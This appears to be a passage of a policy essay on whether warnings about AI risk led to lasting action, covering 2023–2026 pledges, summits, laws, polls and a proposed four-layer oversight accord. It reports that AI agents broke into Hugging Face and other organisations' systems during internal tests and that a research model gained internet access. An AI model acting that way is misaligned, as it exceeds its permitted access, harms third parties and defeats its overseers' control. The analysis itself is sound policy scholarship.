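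The flood research is more relevant to incidents like the break-ins of 2026. Insurance sales rose after each flood and then fell again, which suggests that the effects of repeated warnings do not necessarily accumulate. But in a summary of his research, Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a study of a cluster of cancer cases, in which homeowners seemed to take all the evidence into account. The floods came over several decades, while the cancer cases came within three years. AI incidents also come close together, so people may find it easier to see a pattern in them. But people may also get used to them faster, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings.

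Two of Downs' three conditions for fading attention seem to hold for AI, since few people have suffered serious harm from it so far and many benefit from it. The third, that the subject is no longer exciting, is doubtful because new AI products keep it interesting. The news may therefore keep covering AI for years while attention moves from catastrophe to jobs or the latest model.

Researchers could test this much as Gallagher did. For each AI company, they would need monthly records of things that cost time or money, such as the number of safety staff, the days of testing before a release and the amount of computing power devoted to safety research. They could then compare companies that had suffered an incident with companies that had only heard about it. For governments, they could count hearings, inspectors and budgets. Different patterns would point to different explanations:

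| What happens to the response over several incidents | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It rises each time and returns to the old level | Attention fades |
| It rises less each time, though the incidents are just as serious | People are getting used to them |
| It rises each time and stays higher | People are learning |
| It falls after independent tests show that the danger has shrunk | The fading is reasonable |

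Staff records would help separate forgetting from turnover, since a company could lose its caution because experienced engineers keep leaving, even if none of them forget anything. Surveys should question the same people repeatedly and ask what they have read or done about AI as well as how worried they are. Most of the company records are private, so outsiders could not do this research unless companies published the figures or a law required them to.

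## Whether warnings about AI have changed behaviour

Since 2023, many of the best-known people in AI have warned publicly that it could cause a catastrophe. In 2026, AI agents also reached computers outside the tests they were meant to stay in. By December 2026, enough time had passed to compare what people had asked for with what companies and governments did, and to see how much of that action had lasted.

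### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. No leading company did so.

In May 2023, two months after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran three of the companies building the most capable models. The statement was easier to sign than the letter because it did not ask anyone to stop anything. It is also hard to say whether the world complied, because a government could make something a "global priority" by negotiating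 a treaty or by holding a conference.

Governments and AI companies took several steps to address AI risk in 2023 and 2024. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would not accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

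In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish people for criticizing them, and to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. California adopted part of this in 2025 with a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

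### From safety to security and growth

Much of the government response to warnings about AI did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which ended its reporting rule for developers after less than 15 months. The next month, the international AI safety summit moved to Paris and was renamed the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told attendees that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The 2026 summit, in New Delhi, was called the AI Impact Summit.

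Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and not on bias or free speech. In June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes did not necessarily mean less work on catastrophic risks, since the warnings of 2023 had included weapons and cyberattacks. The British institute went on testing leading models, and the international safety report that Britain commissioned as host of the Bletchley summit was still appearing in 2026. The institutes outlasted the excitement that produced them, as Downs expected agencies to do.

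Some AI companies also weakened their safety promises. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might lower its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

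The familiar reasoning is that stopping achieves little if a rival carries on. But a company with a long lead gives up very little by pausing, so Anthropic had kept its promise for when pausing was easiest and dropped it for a close race, when the company would be under most pressure to hurry.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI searched its records for similar cases, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

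These incidents led the companies to change their behaviour within weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources toward safety. Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models got limited access to the internet, and the company paused again. It also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Pointer (2026) in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*.

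Anthropic's pause is better evidence of correction than anything companies did in 2023, because delaying a product costs money and signing a statement doesn't. The pause came only six months after the company dropped its promise to pause, so the wording of a company's policy may be a poor guide to what it will do after a bad incident.

The September pause was short, though. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted the training on October 1, after cutting off internet access for the training, repairing weaknesses that its own tests had found, and improving its monitoring. OpenAI announced this on October 23.

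OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a trial review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22.

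People could reasonably disagree about what the second pause shows. OpenAI had already paused once and spent more on safety, and another model still got out about a month later, so the first repairs were not enough. But the company noticed the second escape, contained it and paused again, so its detection worked even though its prevention had failed.

### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

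On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on how fast they move, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

The first step, which a company can take alone, progressed much further than the other two, which need rivals to agree. When AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reviewed the situation on December 4, it was still unclear how governments would supervise development in practice or how much oversight the companies would accept.

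The evaluators did find a place in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
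3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board, which reads the auditors' reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The design is sensible because a serious problem would have to get past all four layers. But the accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and it does not specify what auditors should test. The companies choose and pay their own auditors. Four of the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had already promised outside testing in July 2023, so part of what they offered in 2026 was not new.

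The accord has at least produced deadlines. Officials met the companies on December 3 to discuss it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31. The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have held a first board review by then.

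The federal government's other responses were lighter. In June, Trump had signed an order that lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes two more orders that he signed on the day of the accord. One told officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other created a website for government services. On October 4 he announced a task force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, around the beginning of February.

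### What became law

By early December Congress had passed no binding safety rules for frontier developers, despite many proposals, and AP found no clear agreement about which ideas could become law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have given companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop releases. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

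The fastest response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House two days after OpenAI's July disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to be able to shut down their largest systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

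The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to other people, and to incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lawmakers could fix this by changing a few lines, but the gap shows that people can respond quickly to a warning and still miss its cause.

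MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another bill, which would make developers give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release. If the agency ran out of time, the company could release the model anyway, so the protection would depend on whether the agency had enough staff.

Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This makes a law more likely, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds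 of each chamber, which with those seat counts means at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

At the end of 2026, the AI law most likely to pass was one limiting sales of advanced chips to China, which members of both parties wanted to add to the annual defense bill. Such limits might slow China's AI development, but they would not make American companies test their own models more carefully. Congress can act faster when it fears another country than when it fears a technology, as it did after Sputnik.

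California and New York went further. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 but signed a milder one a year later. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York passed a similar law in 2025, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states acted before the break-ins, so these laws are evidence that warnings can lead to rules without a disaster, although the process took more than two years.

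Congress could still undo the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have suspended state AI rules for three years. Its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding certain duties of their own. In November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal law, but Obernolte had not signed on.

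The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers. Its AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

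The EU also retreated by postponing its rules for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but days before the deadline a new law delayed them to December 2027 and, for some products, to August 2028. Governments can strengthen one part of a law while weakening another, so an accurate assessment has to count both advances and retreats.

### Public concern over time

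Polls that repeat a question can test whether the public has become more worried as the warnings have accumulated. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Most of the remaining respondents said they were equally concerned and excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
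| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points in about eight months, then hardly changed for three years. The rise came after ChatGPT's release, in the same months as the open letter and the extinction statement, so the timing can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product. The figures also don't fit a simple version of Downs' issue-attention cycle, because concern never fell back, though worry can outlast attention. The last survey ended about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins in July, so it doesn't measure how people reacted to them.

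In a late September poll by AP and the research center NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, though there is no earlier reading to compare this with. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect workers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Few thought either party would do a better job on AI than the other, and 39% trusted neither.

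Fear of job loss has grown more clearly. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before.

### How AI ranks among voters' priorities

People can worry about AI without voting on it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. Half of registered voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of healthcare, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

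Chapman University asks Americans every year what frightens them, and in April 2026 it included AI for the first time. AI's effect on politics came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, and its effect on the economy came seventh, according to the Greek report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* in Gazzetta. Neither question was about a catastrophe. The margin of error was almost four points, too large to rank the fears from third to tenth place reliably, according to *Nowy strach Amerykanów. AI znalazła się tuż obok widma wojny światowej* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

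AI reached the ballot through data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters also approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centers, including a ban in Ohio (The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026).

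An August survey by the same researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centers in their own words. In response, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. Voters gave politicians a strong reason to make data centers quieter, cleaner and cheaper for their neighbors, but a much weaker reason to worry about AI escaping human control.

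Opposition to data centers could still reduce the larger danger by accident, because a shortage of data centers might slow AI down. Rules on other pollutants helped to end leaded gasoline in much the same way. But companies can build elsewhere, and a data center that ran on clean power and covered its own costs would satisfy many of its neighbors and could be used to train an equally dangerous model.

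### Two readings of the record

People who believe correction is working can point to its speed. The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first warning. The companies published their own failures, stopped some of their work and invited outsiders in. Members of both parties wrote bills, two large states passed laws, and the EU began to enforce one. All this happened before AI caused a catastrophe, which is broadly what Barnett predicted in 2023.

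Others accept these facts but consider most of the response voluntary, late and easy to reverse. The companies could end their pauses whenever they chose. The accord came only after models had broken into other people's computers, although outside testing had been promised long before. Biden's order lasted until the next president took office, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when a competitor was close behind. Investors had little reason to insist on more, and weeks after the September pause they were competing for shares in Anthropic.

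The two readings differ mainly on how much of companies' response to one incident lasts until the next. Suppose each serious incident leads companies to add 30 days of testing before every release, and competition then leads them to drop 20 of those days. After five incidents, they would be testing for 50 days longer than at the start. If they dropped all 30 days each time, they would be back where they began, even if each response looked impressive at the time.

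The record so far is mixed. Commitments that depended on one company or one president often disappeared within about two and a half years. Laws and agencies have lasted better, though governments renamed the agencies and delayed parts of the laws. This favors the second reading for most of what happened in 2026, because the pauses and the accord are the kind of response that tends to disappear. But it is too early to know whether the accord will last, and the pauses may have left security better than it was.

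The record also doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings. Companies would probably have improved their security after a break-in even if nobody had mentioned extinction, because customers don't want an agent that attacks third parties. The 2023 warnings deserve more credit for things that companies and governments would have been less likely to create without them, such as institutes that test whether models can help with weapons.

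### What would tell them apart

Several events before the end of 2028 should help to decide between the two readings.

| When | Sign that correction is working | Sign that it is voluntary and reversible |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027, when the accord's deadlines fall | Auditors publish findings, and a company delays a release because of one | Companies miss the dates or keep every finding secret |
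| 2027, as New York's law takes effect | The state penalizes a company that hides an incident | Congress overrides state laws without an equally strict federal one |
| 2027 and 2028, under the new Congress | A law requires outside testing of the most capable models | Congress acts only on chips and data centers |
| December 2027 and August 2028, when the EU's postponed rules start | They start on time | The EU postpones them again |
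| After the next serious incident | Outsiders confirm the repairs before training resumes | The company decides alone |
| After a year without a serious incident | Safety staff and testing time stay at their new level | Both shrink |

Hiring auditors would be weak evidence, because companies will probably do it whichever reading is correct. It is cheap, and the White House is watching. A much harder test would be an auditor's objection to a product worth billions of dollars. If the company releases the product anyway and faces no consequences, the fourth layer of the accord will have proved to have no real force. If the board delays the release while a rival goes ahead, that would be the clearest evidence yet that a voluntary promise can survive competition.

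A new federal law would also be strong evidence of correction, depending on its details. Congress could set reporting deadlines and large fines but still exempt unreleased models, as the Kill Switch Act seems to. A weak federal law could also override stronger state laws, leaving developers with fewer duties than before.

A year without an incident would be easy to overlook because it would produce no news, and its effects would be hard to measure while companies keep most of their figures private. The presidential election of November 2028 will put similar pressure on the government's response. The change of president in 2025 ended Biden's reporting rule, and a measure that survives the next change of president will have proved more durable than his order.
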